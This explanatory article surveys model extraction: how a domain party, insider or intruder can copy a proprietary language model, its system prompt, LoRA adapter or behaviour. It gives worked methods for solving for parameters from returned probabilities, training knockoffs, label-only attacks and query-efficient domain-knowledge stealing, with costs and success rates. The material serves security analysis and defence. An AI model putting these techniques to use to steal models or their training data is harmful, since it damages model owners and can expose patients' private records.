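# Theft of Proprietary Language Models, Prompts and Adapters When a Model Is Adapted to Another Party's Domain

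## What the domain party can see when a proprietary model is adapted

The owner of a proprietary language model sells access to it and keeps its inner workings secret. Such models learn mostly from public text, so they tend to lack what a hospital, bank or insurer keeps in its own files, and owners often adapt them for organisations that hold such data. During adaptation, the organisation may see the model's answers, the scores behind those answers, values from inside the network, a compressed version of the model, or the whole model file. Any of these can help the organisation, or anyone who gets into its systems, to build a copy. Researchers use the term model extraction for building a copy of a model, or recovering some of its parameters, from what it returns when queried.

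A hospital might want to use a company's large model to draft discharge letters and assign diagnosis codes. The company is the model owner, and the hospital, which holds years of letters and codes, is the domain party. *Grounding Foundation Models through Federated Transfer Learning* (Kang, Fan and colleagues, 2023) explains that sending the hospital's records to the company puts patients' privacy at risk, while sending the full model to the hospital puts the company's ownership of the model at risk.

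The company has four things to lose. Its base weights are the numbers, often billions, that pretraining produced. The system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that an application places before the user's input. For the hospital, it might fix the layout of a letter and list the advice the model must never give. The adapter is a small set of extra parameters, trained on the hospital's task and added to the base model. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the input, serve the same purpose and count as adapters. The fourth is the adapted model's behaviour, meaning the codes and wording it produces for each patient. A rival can copy this behaviour without obtaining any of the company's files.

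Not all of these are at risk in every case. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider whose base model anyone can download, so only the adapter is secret. In other designs it reviews, the adapter belongs to the party with the data, so the provider has no adapter to protect. The hospital also has reason to worry about theft of the company's property. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) points out that a successful copy can let an attacker recover training data, which for an adapter trained on discharge letters includes information about patients.

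### From text to scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The tokens of a letter pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, its hidden representation. After the last layer the model has to score every candidate for the next token. Call the final hidden representation *h*. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the output projection, and obtains one raw score per token on the list:

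*z* = *W*<sub>out</sub> *h*

These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>)

Softmax discards only the overall level of the logits. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and adding 5 to all three logits leaves those probabilities unchanged. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are one apart, just as the logits were. A party that receives log-probabilities for every token can therefore learn nearly as much as one that receives the logits.

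A model's hidden representation is much shorter than the vector of logits computed from it, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's LLaMA models have hidden representations of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens; GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proves that all the logits such a model can produce lie in a space with no more dimensions than the hidden representation, so they can vary far less freely than their number suggests.

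Fine-tuning means continuing the training on the hospital's own examples. Done in full, it changes every weight and leaves the company with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix *W* and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

*W′* = *W* + *AB*

If *W* has *d* rows and *d* columns, then *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *d* columns, where the rank *r* is a small number such as 4. Training changes only *A* and *B*. In OpenAI's GPT-3, *d* is 12,288, so one matrix *W* holds about 151 million numbers. With *r* = 4, *A* and *B* together hold 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 numbers, which is 1,536 times fewer. By adapting two kinds of matrix in each layer of GPT-3 this way, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores an adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

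This saves the company a lot, since a hundred customers can share one base model. It also makes theft easier, because a 35-megabyte file is easy to smuggle out, and someone who already has the base weights needs to work out about a hundred thousand unknowns per matrix instead of 151 million.

### Where the model runs

In the most familiar arrangement, the hospital uploads its examples to the company, which trains and hosts the adapted model. The hospital then sends queries and receives answers. What it receives besides the text depends on the product. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, lists an option to return the log-probability of each output token and another, logit bias, that lets the customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Support varies by model. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's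 developer forum, a developer quoted an error message to expect from GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

As of 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no provider that had ever offered full logits. Finlayson and colleagues think the likely reason is the size of the full output, and perhaps also fear of abuse. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder. A hospital that queries a hosted model today may well see only text.

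Self-serve hosted fine-tuning is becoming harder to buy from at least one large supplier. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* notice, the company closed it on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models under them. Without a separate deal, a hospital that turns to OpenAI now would have to adapt the model through its prompt. OpenAI also scheduled its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the text into their application code. If that code runs on the hospital's own servers, the hospital's administrators can read the system prompt.

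The company can instead give the hospital the weights. The hospital then trains and runs the model on its own machines, and no patient record leaves the building. Privacy law gives hospitals a strong reason to want this, though many could not host the largest models. The hospital can read every weight, the adapter and every value the network computes. To reveal less, the company can send only an emulator, a compressed and deliberately weakened version of the model on which the hospital trains an adapter.

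The hospital and the company can also train jointly while the hospital keeps its data and the company keeps its model. Split learning, as formulated by Kang and colleagues, divides the network into pieces. The hospital runs the first layers on its own letters and passes the resulting hidden representations to the company, which runs most of the network; either side can hold the last layers. Distillation is a looser form of joint training, in which the hospital trains a small model of its own to imitate the logits that the company's model gives on agreed inputs. But in every round the hospital receives numbers that the company computed with its secret parameters, and these can be enough to copy an adapter. From the hidden representations of 32 examples, Xie and colleagues built a copy that gave the original adapter's answer on 99.2% of test inputs.

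The table orders what can reach the hospital, from least to most.

| What the domain party receives | Where it arises | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Hosted model | One chosen token at each step |
| Log-probabilities | Hosted model, if the interface offers them | A score for the chosen token, sometimes for the highest few |
| Logits | Joint training, distillation | A score for every token, or for every class in a classification task |
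| Hidden representations | Joint training | Thousands of numbers per token in a large model |
| Emulator | Compressed model sent out for training | A complete but weaker model |
| Full weights | Model handed over | Everything |

The order is only approximate. A classifier that chooses between two diagnoses has two logits per letter, which reveal little more than its answer, while a text model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000. The order also hides a difference in kind between hidden representations and emulators. The hospital receives text, scores and hidden representations one query at a time, so the company can count, log and charge for the queries, and can stop answering them. Once the hospital has an emulator or the weights on its own disks, it can run as many queries as it likes without the company seeing them.

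### Is exposure inevitable?

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Collaborative Power of Large and Small Models for Domain Tasks*, start from the same bind as Kang and colleagues and write it down as an optimisation problem. A large model with parameters *θ*<sub>L</sub> and a small model with parameters *θ*<sub>S</sub> work together on a task, using private data *D* and some strategy *T* for exchanging knowledge. The goal is to choose the trainable parameters so as to

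maximise *F*(*θ*<sub>L</sub>, *D*, *θ*<sub>S</sub>, *T*)

subject to *M*<sub>p</sub> ≤ *ε*<sub>p</sub>, *M*<sub>e</sub> ≤ *ε*<sub>e</sub>, *M*<sub>L</sub> ≤ *ε*<sub>L</sub>

*F* measures how well the system does the domain task, for example the share of diagnosis codes it gets right. *M*<sub>p</sub> measures how much private data leaks, *M*<sub>e</sub> how much computing the domain party must do on its own hardware, and *M*<sub>L</sub> how much of the large model leaks. Each *ε* is the highest value of the corresponding *M* the parties will tolerate.

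The printed formula seems to contain an error. Liu and colleagues make model leakage depend on information flowing from the small model to the large one, and data leakage on information flowing from the large model to the small one. But the hospital can only learn about the company's model from what the company sends, so the two symbols are probably swapped. The error doesn't affect the idea that model leakage is a quantity and that a company can decide how much of it to accept.

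That seems to conflict with a claim later in the same paper. Liu and colleagues argue that centralised adaptation of a large model, directly on the domain data and in one place, "inevitably exposes model details to domain party." They give this as a reason to let large and small models exchange limited knowledge instead, but they report no measurement to support it. Whether the claim is true depends on what "model details" means. If a single answer counts as a detail, the claim is true for every customer of every chatbot and isn't specific to hospitals. If details are parameters, the claim is clearly true when the company hands over the weights, but not obviously true when the company hosts the model and returns text.

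Their own survey ranks joint methods by how much of the large model each one exposes. Split learning passes on values from the middle of the network, collaborative decoding (where a large and a small model choose tokens together) passes on logits, and retrieval (where the large model answers using documents that a small model looks up) needs only the final output. By that ranking, a hospital that sends queries to a centrally adapted, hosted model sees as little of the model as one that uses retrieval, and less than one that takes part in split learning. Some of the collaborative methods thus expose more of the large model than hosted central adaptation does, though that is one form of the practice they are meant to replace.

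Liu and colleagues also say that shared logits and representations contain no information about a model's architecture. This is false for logits, since Carlini and colleagues used output scores to find the width of two OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. It is better to ask how much of a model a domain party can rebuild, with which kind of access and at what price, than to claim that exposure is inevitable.

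### What counts as a copy

Answering that requires a measure of success, but Liu and colleagues leave theirs, *M*<sub>L</sub>, unspecified. The usual definitions come from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which classifies attackers by their goals.

The easiest aim is task accuracy, which means the copy should be right as often as the original. A hospital that only wants to stop paying its licence fee would be content with that. A harder aim is agreement, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity, the share of test inputs on which copy and original give the same answer, mistakes included. The two measures can differ. Suppose that the company's model assigns the right one of two codes to 900 letters out of 1,000. A copy might get 920 right and still agree with the original on only 880, because it corrects 70 of the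 original's errors and makes 50 new ones. It would be more accurate than the original but a mediocre replica of it. Agreement matters most to an attacker on reconnaissance, who wants a copy for rehearsing attacks against the real system and is especially interested in the original's mistakes.

Agreement figures need a baseline, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of inputs even if they were built independently. Xie and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the data owner's examples alone, with no access to the adapter. On three of their four tasks it agreed with the provider's model on up to 92.2% of inputs, so the leak contributed the difference between a figure like that and 99.2%. Agreement is also a better measure for diagnosis codes, which either match or do not, than for discharge letters, which can be worded differently and mean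 the same thing.

Functional equivalence is a stricter goal than agreement on a test set, because the copy must give the same output as the original on every possible input. Exact recovery of all the weights is the most ambitious goal, and Jagielski and colleagues show that for many networks no number of queries can achieve it, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In a network built from the common ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their weights, also changes nothing. LoRA has a similar ambiguity. For any invertible *r* × *r* matrix *C*, the pair *AC* and *C*<sup>−1</sup>*B* has the same product as *A* and *B*, so a thief can at best learn the product, which is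 enough to reproduce the adapter's effect.

Even a functionally equivalent copy can take too many queries to make. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks, 3*k* units wide, that take on the order of *p*<sup>*k*</sup> queries to copy, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. For images with 256 levels per pixel and a network only 30 units wide, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. They designed these networks to be hard to copy, and a network trained for a real task may be much easier. Still, in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Attackers therefore try to copy only part of the model, such as its last layer or its adapter, or only its behaviour.

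### Who might do the copying

The most obvious potential attacker is the hospital as an institution, which is the case Xie and colleagues study. Their data owner follows the agreed procedure, keeps whatever it receives, and may add extra public sentences to its training batches to get more answers. Because none of this breaks the procedure's rules, checking the hospital's compliance would not detect the attack.

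Other people who reach the model through the hospital see different things. A doctor or patient using a chat window sees only text, even if the hospital's software receives log-probabilities. A member of the technical staff may hold the access key and the stored logs, and can then see as much as the hospital does. An intruder gets whatever is on the compromised machine. In the hosted arrangement, that might be an access key and a store of past answers. The company can revoke the key once someone notices the intrusion, but it cannot take back the answers. If the weights or the adapter are stored on the hospital's disks, the intruder can copy the file without needing an extraction attack.

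To the company, queries from a patient, a doctor, the hospital itself or an intruder who holds the hospital's key can all look like traffic from a single customer. OpenAI lets developers attach a stable identifier for each end user, preferably a hashed name or email address, to help detect people who may be violating its policies. The hospital's software has to supply this identifier, so it is more useful for detecting misuse by a patient or doctor than by the hospital or an intruder with its key.

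## The first extraction attacks: solving for parameters and training a knockoff

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, traced model extraction back to 2005 but found that most of the work had appeared since 2016. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed how to calculate a model's parameters from its answers. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) showed how to train a copy of a much larger model. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) built its two test attacks on the Tramèr and Orekondy papers.

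### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr and colleagues attacked small models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload a table of data, trained a model on it and answered queries about new cases. Google and BigML also let customers sell access to the finished model, so a hospital could have charged others to use its risk score. All four services returned a probability along with each label.

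Take a logistic regression that predicts from *d* numbers, such as age and blood pressure, whether a patient will be back in hospital within a month. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

The attacker chooses *x* and sees *p*. Rearranging gives

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*

The attacker can compute the left side, known as the log-odds, and the right side is linear in the unknowns. The unknowns are *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 queries give *d* + 1 linear equations. These have exactly one solution if none follows from the others.

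Suppose the secret model has two inputs, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. Three queries are enough to find all three numbers.

| Query | Returned probability | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives *w*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = −1. The table rounds the log-odds to one decimal. Without that rounding, the three-decimal probabilities give 2.000, −0.996 and 0.498. Probabilities with more decimals would bring these closer to the true values, and Amazon returned 16 significant digits.

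On a range of two-class datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, such an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model takes, not on how much data it was trained on, so copying a model trained on data from a million patients takes no more queries than copying one with the same inputs trained on data from a thousand.

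With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker has to solve them numerically. This took 260 queries on average for multiclass logistic regressions, and the copies again matched the originals on every tested input. Small neural networks took more queries. For one with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries gave 98.17% agreement on test data, and 11,125 queries gave 99.96%. The numerical method isn't guaranteed to find the right parameters for a neural network, because it can converge on others that fit the answers fairly well.

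Tramèr and colleagues also used a copied model to recover training data. They used 41,216 queries to copy a model that recognised the faces of 40 people, then ran an existing reconstruction attack on the copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those obtained from the real model. Attacking the real model through its query interface would have taken about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40.

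Decision trees needed a different method. A tree puts each input through a series of tests (is the patient over 60? is the ward surgical?) until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Raising the age from 61 to 62 usually doesn't change the output, so the attacker has no equation to solve. But many leaves have a unique combination of label and score, which the attacker can use to recognise them.

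The attacker might start with a 50-year-old patient and note the answer, then change the age to 0 and to 100 while keeping everything else the same. If the answer changes, the tree tests age on the path to the original leaf, and repeatedly halving the interval finds the thresholds, say 40 and 60. Doing this for every input yields all the conditions for reaching that leaf. The attacker then tries values just outside those conditions to reach new leaves, and continues until no new ones turn up.

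BigML made its decision trees easier to extract by accepting queries with inputs missing. If the tree needed a missing value, the service returned the score stored at that point in the tree, which let Tramèr and colleagues rebuild trees from the top down. For a tree with 318 leaves, trained on tax data, this cut the queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609.

To test live services, Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. On BigML they copied a decision tree for credit scoring with 1,150 queries, which took about ten and a half minutes, mostly waiting for replies. On Amazon they spent 15 cents on 1,485 queries to copy a model that predicts income from census data. Amazon sorted numerical inputs into bins before using them, so the attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by watching for changes in the output. Both copies matched the originals on every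 tested input.

### When the service withholds its scores

Tramèr and colleagues found that returning only labels, the obvious defense, slowed the attacks but did not stop them. With labels alone, the attacker has to search for points where the label flips, because *w*·*x* + *b* is close to zero there. For two-class linear models, a 2005 method of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Repeatedly training a provisional copy and querying the points where its predictions were least certain gave over 99% agreement with the original model after 827 queries.

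Multiclass regressions took an average of 26,000 queries, a hundredfold increase, which would cost $2.60 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. Small neural networks were harder to copy, and 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues thought more queries might raise the agreement, but weren't sure the attack would then cost less than paying for the service. They did not try to copy decision trees from labels alone.

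Rounding the scores was a weaker defense than removing them. Rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack on multiclass regressions. Rounding to two or three did, but the attack still did far better than one using only labels.

### Training a knockoff

Solving for parameters works only if the model is small and the attacker knows or can guess what kind of model it is. Orekondy and colleagues tried the approach on image classifiers with dozens of layers and got results no better than chance, so they tried to copy the models' behaviour instead.

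Their attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data, or even what its output classes mean. The attacker takes a large pool of public images, sends some of them to the victim and stores the probabilities that come back. The attacker then trains a network, the knockoff, to reproduce those probabilities. If *y*<sub>k</sub> is the probability the victim gives to class *k* and *ŷ*<sub>k</sub> is the knockoff's, training minimises

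−Σ<sub>k</sub> *y*<sub>k</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>k</sub>

This is the usual way to train a classifier, except that the victim's probabilities take the place of labels from human experts.

Orekondy and colleagues compared two ways of choosing images. The first draws them at random. The second, an adaptive method, groups them by category and uses the victim's answers to decide which categories to query more. It favours images that the victim classifies with high confidence, images that the victim assigns to classes it has not predicted recently, and images on which the knockoff's prediction still differs from the victim's.

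The table shows results after 60,000 queries from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs. Figures in brackets give the knockoff's accuracy as a fraction of the victim's.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Knockoff, random images | Knockoff, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% (0.96) | 76.2% (0.97) |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% (0.89) | 69.7% (0.91) |
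| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% (0.82) | 44.6% (0.77) |

The bird result is surprising, since only about 1% of the 200 species appear as categories in ImageNet. A likely explanation is that the victim must divide its probability among bird species whatever the picture shows, and how it does so reveals which shapes and colours it associates with each species.

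The adaptive method gained little here. It did much better when Orekondy and colleagues added the victim's own training images to the pool. It then needed 10,000 queries to match the accuracy on birds that random choice reached with 60,000. A hospital that had supplied the training data would have those images, unlike an outsider, so the domain party is a stronger attacker than the one in the paper.

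The medical model was the hardest to copy. ImageNet has no retinal scans, and the adaptive method made the knockoff worse, although Orekondy and colleagues say it improved accuracy for every victim. They attribute the weak result to the victim being confident about every image, which left the method with nothing to learn from. The ratio of 0.82 for random images also overstates the knockoff's success. With five equally common grades, guessing scores 20%, so the victim is 38.1 percentage points better than guessing and the knockoff 27.7, or 73% as much. All these figures measure accuracy, not how often the knockoff agrees with the victim.

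Hiding scores weakened the attack more here than in the later language experiments. On the 256-object task, a knockoff trained on labels alone kept 76 to 84% of its accuracy. It kept 91% when trained on two scores per image and 96% when trained on five. Rounding the scores to two decimals lowered accuracy by only 1%.

Orekondy and colleagues also tested their attack on a commercial service that describes faces. With $30 worth of queries, they trained knockoffs with 76 to 82% of its accuracy. They could not use random photographs this time, because the service returned nothing unless it found a face. They also had no access to the service's test data, so they built test sets from its answers and checked them by hand. This result is therefore closer to a measure of agreement with the service than their other results are.

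The victims and knockoffs in the main experiments had all started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the attack to test how much it depended on such assumptions. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack still worked when the attacker used a different architecture, as long as both models had started from pretrained networks. Using public images also reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Later attacks that generate their own images need millions of queries instead of thousands, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

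### Copying language models with nonsense

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, and developers began to fine-tune it for their own tasks. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) asked whether someone with no examples of the task could copy a fine-tuned model.

Their attacker downloaded the public BERT, queried the victim and fine-tuned BERT on the answers. Some queries were real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others were strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary. For tasks with two-part inputs, Krishna and colleagues added a simple rule. When the task was to answer a question about a passage, for instance, they built the question from words in the passage, with a question word in front and a question mark at the end. Most of the resulting queries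 made no sense to a human reader.

They estimated costs from Google's prices for similar services. For the passage task, scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Agreement of the Wikipedia copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
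| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |

For the sentiment task, a tenth of the queries, costing about $6, still produced a copy that scored 89.6%. The copy for the yes-or-no task is much weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Using fifty times as many queries, at a cost of $516, raised the copy's score to 72.7%.

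Nonsense questions can help train a copy because some of a victim's answers to them reflect the task, though much of what it answers is peculiar to that victim. Krishna and colleagues trained five victims on the same passages and questions, changing only the random starting point. The five agreed with one another at a score of 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on questions built from Wikipedia text, and 41.2 on random words. Copies trained on questions where the five agreed did better than copies trained on the same number of other questions. People couldn't see the pattern in these nonsense questions. Three annotators matched the victims' answers exactly on at most 23% of them, compared with 77% of real questions.

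In the same experiment, models trained separately on the original data agreed with each other at 90.4 on the passage task, while the best copy agreed with its victim at 86.6. The copy was a useful substitute, but it matched the victim less closely than a model trained on the original data would.

Returning only labels, without scores, hardly protected the victims. The copy's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3% on sentiment and by less than one point on the other two tasks. The contrast with the image knockoffs probably comes from the number of classes. With only two or three classes, scores add little to the label, but with 256, the label alone omits how the victim ranked the other 255.

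Researchers soon used such copies for further attacks. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) used them to craft inputs that fool the original model. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) used them to infer private attributes, and found that having the copy made the leak of those attributes worse.

### Why a shared base model makes copying cheaper

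When a company fine-tunes BERT, most of what the finished model can do comes from pretraining. Pretrained BERT already represents grammar and word meaning, and fine-tuning adds one small layer and adjusts the rest slightly. An attacker can download the same pretrained model and use the victim's answers only to teach it the task, which takes far fewer examples than pretraining.

Krishna and colleagues measured how much this pretraining helps by repeating the passage attack with a network that lacked it. The network scored 79.5 when trained on real questions with the victim's answers, so it could learn the task. When trained on nonsense questions made from Wikipedia text, it scored 58.9, about 20 points lower. A copy that started from BERT and trained on such nonsense questions scored only 4.5 points below the victim, which had learned from real ones.

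This shows that a good base model helps the attacker, who may also gain from using the same base as the victim. BERT comes in a large and a small version, and Krishna and colleagues tried all four pairings of victim and attacker on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Victim's base | Attacker's base | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 77.8% |
| Small | Large | 76.3% |
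| Small | Small | 75.7% |
| Large | Small | 72.5% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of matching the attacker's model to the victim's. An attacker with the small version did 3.2 points better against a victim built on the small version than against one built on the large version, even though the large version is the stronger model. But the strength of the attacker's model matters more than matching. On the passage task, an attacker who copied a BERT victim using XLNet, a different and better public model, scored 89.2, while one who used BERT scored 86.1.

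A company with a proprietary base model is therefore better protected than one that adapts a public model, as long as its base is stronger than any model the attacker can download. This advantage shrinks each time someone releases a better public model.

### What carries over to generative models

Zhao and colleagues describe attacks on large language models that follow the same steps of writing queries, collecting responses and training a substitute. The earlier results apply less well to these models because a generative model's output is open-ended. A sentiment model has two possible answers, while a 300-token discharge letter, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, is one of 10<sup>1500</sup> possible sequences.

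A 300-token letter gives the attacker 300 token choices to learn from, compared with one from a sentiment label. But each choice depends on the text before it, so if the copy departs from the original in the second sentence, it has to generate the rest of the letter from text the original didn't produce.

An attacker who receives only text can't solve equations for a model's parameters as Tramèr and colleagues did. Their label-only attacks are also hard to apply, because they change a number slightly until the label flips, and a word can't be changed slightly in the same way. Krishna and colleagues tried a comparable search on text with limited success. If an interface returns scores, an attacker can still use part of the equation-solving method to recover a language model's last layer, which is a linear map.

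The other obstacle is size. Tramèr and colleagues used up to five queries per parameter on a network with 2,225 parameters, and a large language model has billions. Even if an attacker could make that many queries, solving for the parameters had already stopped working on the image classifiers that Orekondy and colleagues studied, and the same problem would arise here. A LoRA adapter on a public base model is a more realistic target.

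How hard it is to copy a model's behaviour depends more on the breadth of its task than on its size. The models Krishna and colleagues copied were large for their time, but each did one narrow job. The hospital's model assigns diagnosis codes and writes letters, and assigning codes is much closer to those narrow jobs. But a hospital chooses among thousands of codes, and with that many classes, withholding the scores may protect the model more than it did in the BERT experiments.

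## Copying a domain-adapted language model through its answers

Suppose the hospital receives only text from the company's hosted model and wants its own model to do the same job. It chooses prompts, such as the notes of patients about to go home, and stores the letters and diagnosis codes that come back. It then fine-tunes an open model on these pairs, usually by training a LoRA adapter, and tests the copy on notes it held back. Orekondy and colleagues made their knockoff image classifiers in much the same way.

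The hospital can collect the question-and-answer pairs it needs to train a copy with almost no extra work. If it discharges 100 patients a day, five days of ordinary use give it 500 pairs, and the company sees only the traffic it expects. An outsider has to invent the questions, and recent attacks try to do that with as few queries as possible.

### What each answer teaches the copy

Let *y*<sub>t</sub> be the token at position *t* of the answer, and let *c*<sub>t</sub> be everything that comes before it, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. The copy gives each possible next token a probability *q*. If the attacker has only the text, training minimises

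*L*<sub>text</sub> = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>t</sub>)

This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, and it is small when the copy would have found the company's answer likely. If the interface also returns the original's probability *p* for every token *v* on the list, the attacker can use

*L*<sub>prob</sub> = −Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> *p*(*v* | *c*<sub>t</sub>) log *q*(*v* | *c*<sub>t</sub>)

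which is the knockoff loss summed over the positions in the answer.

Suppose the company's model is writing a letter and is about to name an antibiotic. It gives amoxicillin a probability of 0.67, doxycycline 0.24 and azithromycin 0.09, assuming each name is one token. The finished letter contains only one of these names, probably amoxicillin, and gives the copy no information about how the model ranked the other two. Training the copy on the probabilities instead would give it all three numbers.

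An attacker who can't see the probabilities can estimate them by repeating the query and counting how often each token appears. If the service draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, estimating the 0.24 with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 73 draws from the same context, and a standard error of one point takes about 1,800. The two losses are equal when averaged over many such draws, so training on text leads towards the same copy but needs more queries. If the service always picks the most likely token, repeating the query only returns amoxicillin again. Having the probabilities helps little wherever the model is nearly certain of the next token, as it will be for much of a formulaic letter.

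### Exploring a field with 500 questions

*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for someone who sees only the target's text output and has no documents or word lists from its field. The attacker starts with a few open questions that contain no technical terms. A program picks out specialist terms from the replies, and the attacker keeps those that reappear when it asks the target for concepts only from that field. Each remaining term, such as anaphylaxis, leads to four questions: what it is, what kinds there are, what it does and what it is part of.

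The attacker then has to decide which question to spend a query on. The copy drafts an answer to each waiting question, and the attacker sends the target the question whose draft has the highest perplexity. For a draft of *n* tokens *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>, that is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>t</sub> log *q*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *c*<sub>t</sub>))

A perplexity of 1 means the copy predicted every token with complete certainty. At a perplexity of 10, its uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is only a rough guide to what the copy has not learned.

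The attacker adds the target's answer to the training set. If the answer differs too much in meaning from the copy's draft, the attacker asks the target to explain the mistake. If the answer covers several topics, the attacker splits it by topic and queues a follow-up question about each part. At regular intervals, the attacker also picks a question from the topic covered least so far. The attacker then trains the copy on everything collected so far and starts the next round.

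Li and colleagues compared their attack with two older ones under a limit of 500 queries. Model Leeching sends the target a fixed list of questions, while EvoKD starts with the questions on which the copy's answers are least certain. Both received questions from public exam collections, which gave them an advantage in subject matter. But Li and colleagues had removed the part of EvoKD that writes its own questions, so they did not test the full method.

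The table gives accuracy for copies built on LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the other columns, shows how much of the accuracy gap between the open model and the target the new attack closed.

| Task | Open model before | Model Leeching | EvoKD | New attack | Target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA: clinical exam questions | 49.0% | 58.1% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 75.5% | 49% |
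| PubMedQA: questions on medical research abstracts | 55.3% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 79% |
| ChemProt: how chemicals act on proteins | 24.7% | 44.7% | 40.3% | 43.1% | 64.9% | 46% |
| FOMC: US central bank statements | 41.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 54.0% | 67.1% | 50% |
| HeadLine: financial headlines | 78.7% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 88.3% | 54% |
| FPB: sentiment in financial reports | 65.9% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 68.8% | 73.0% | 41% |

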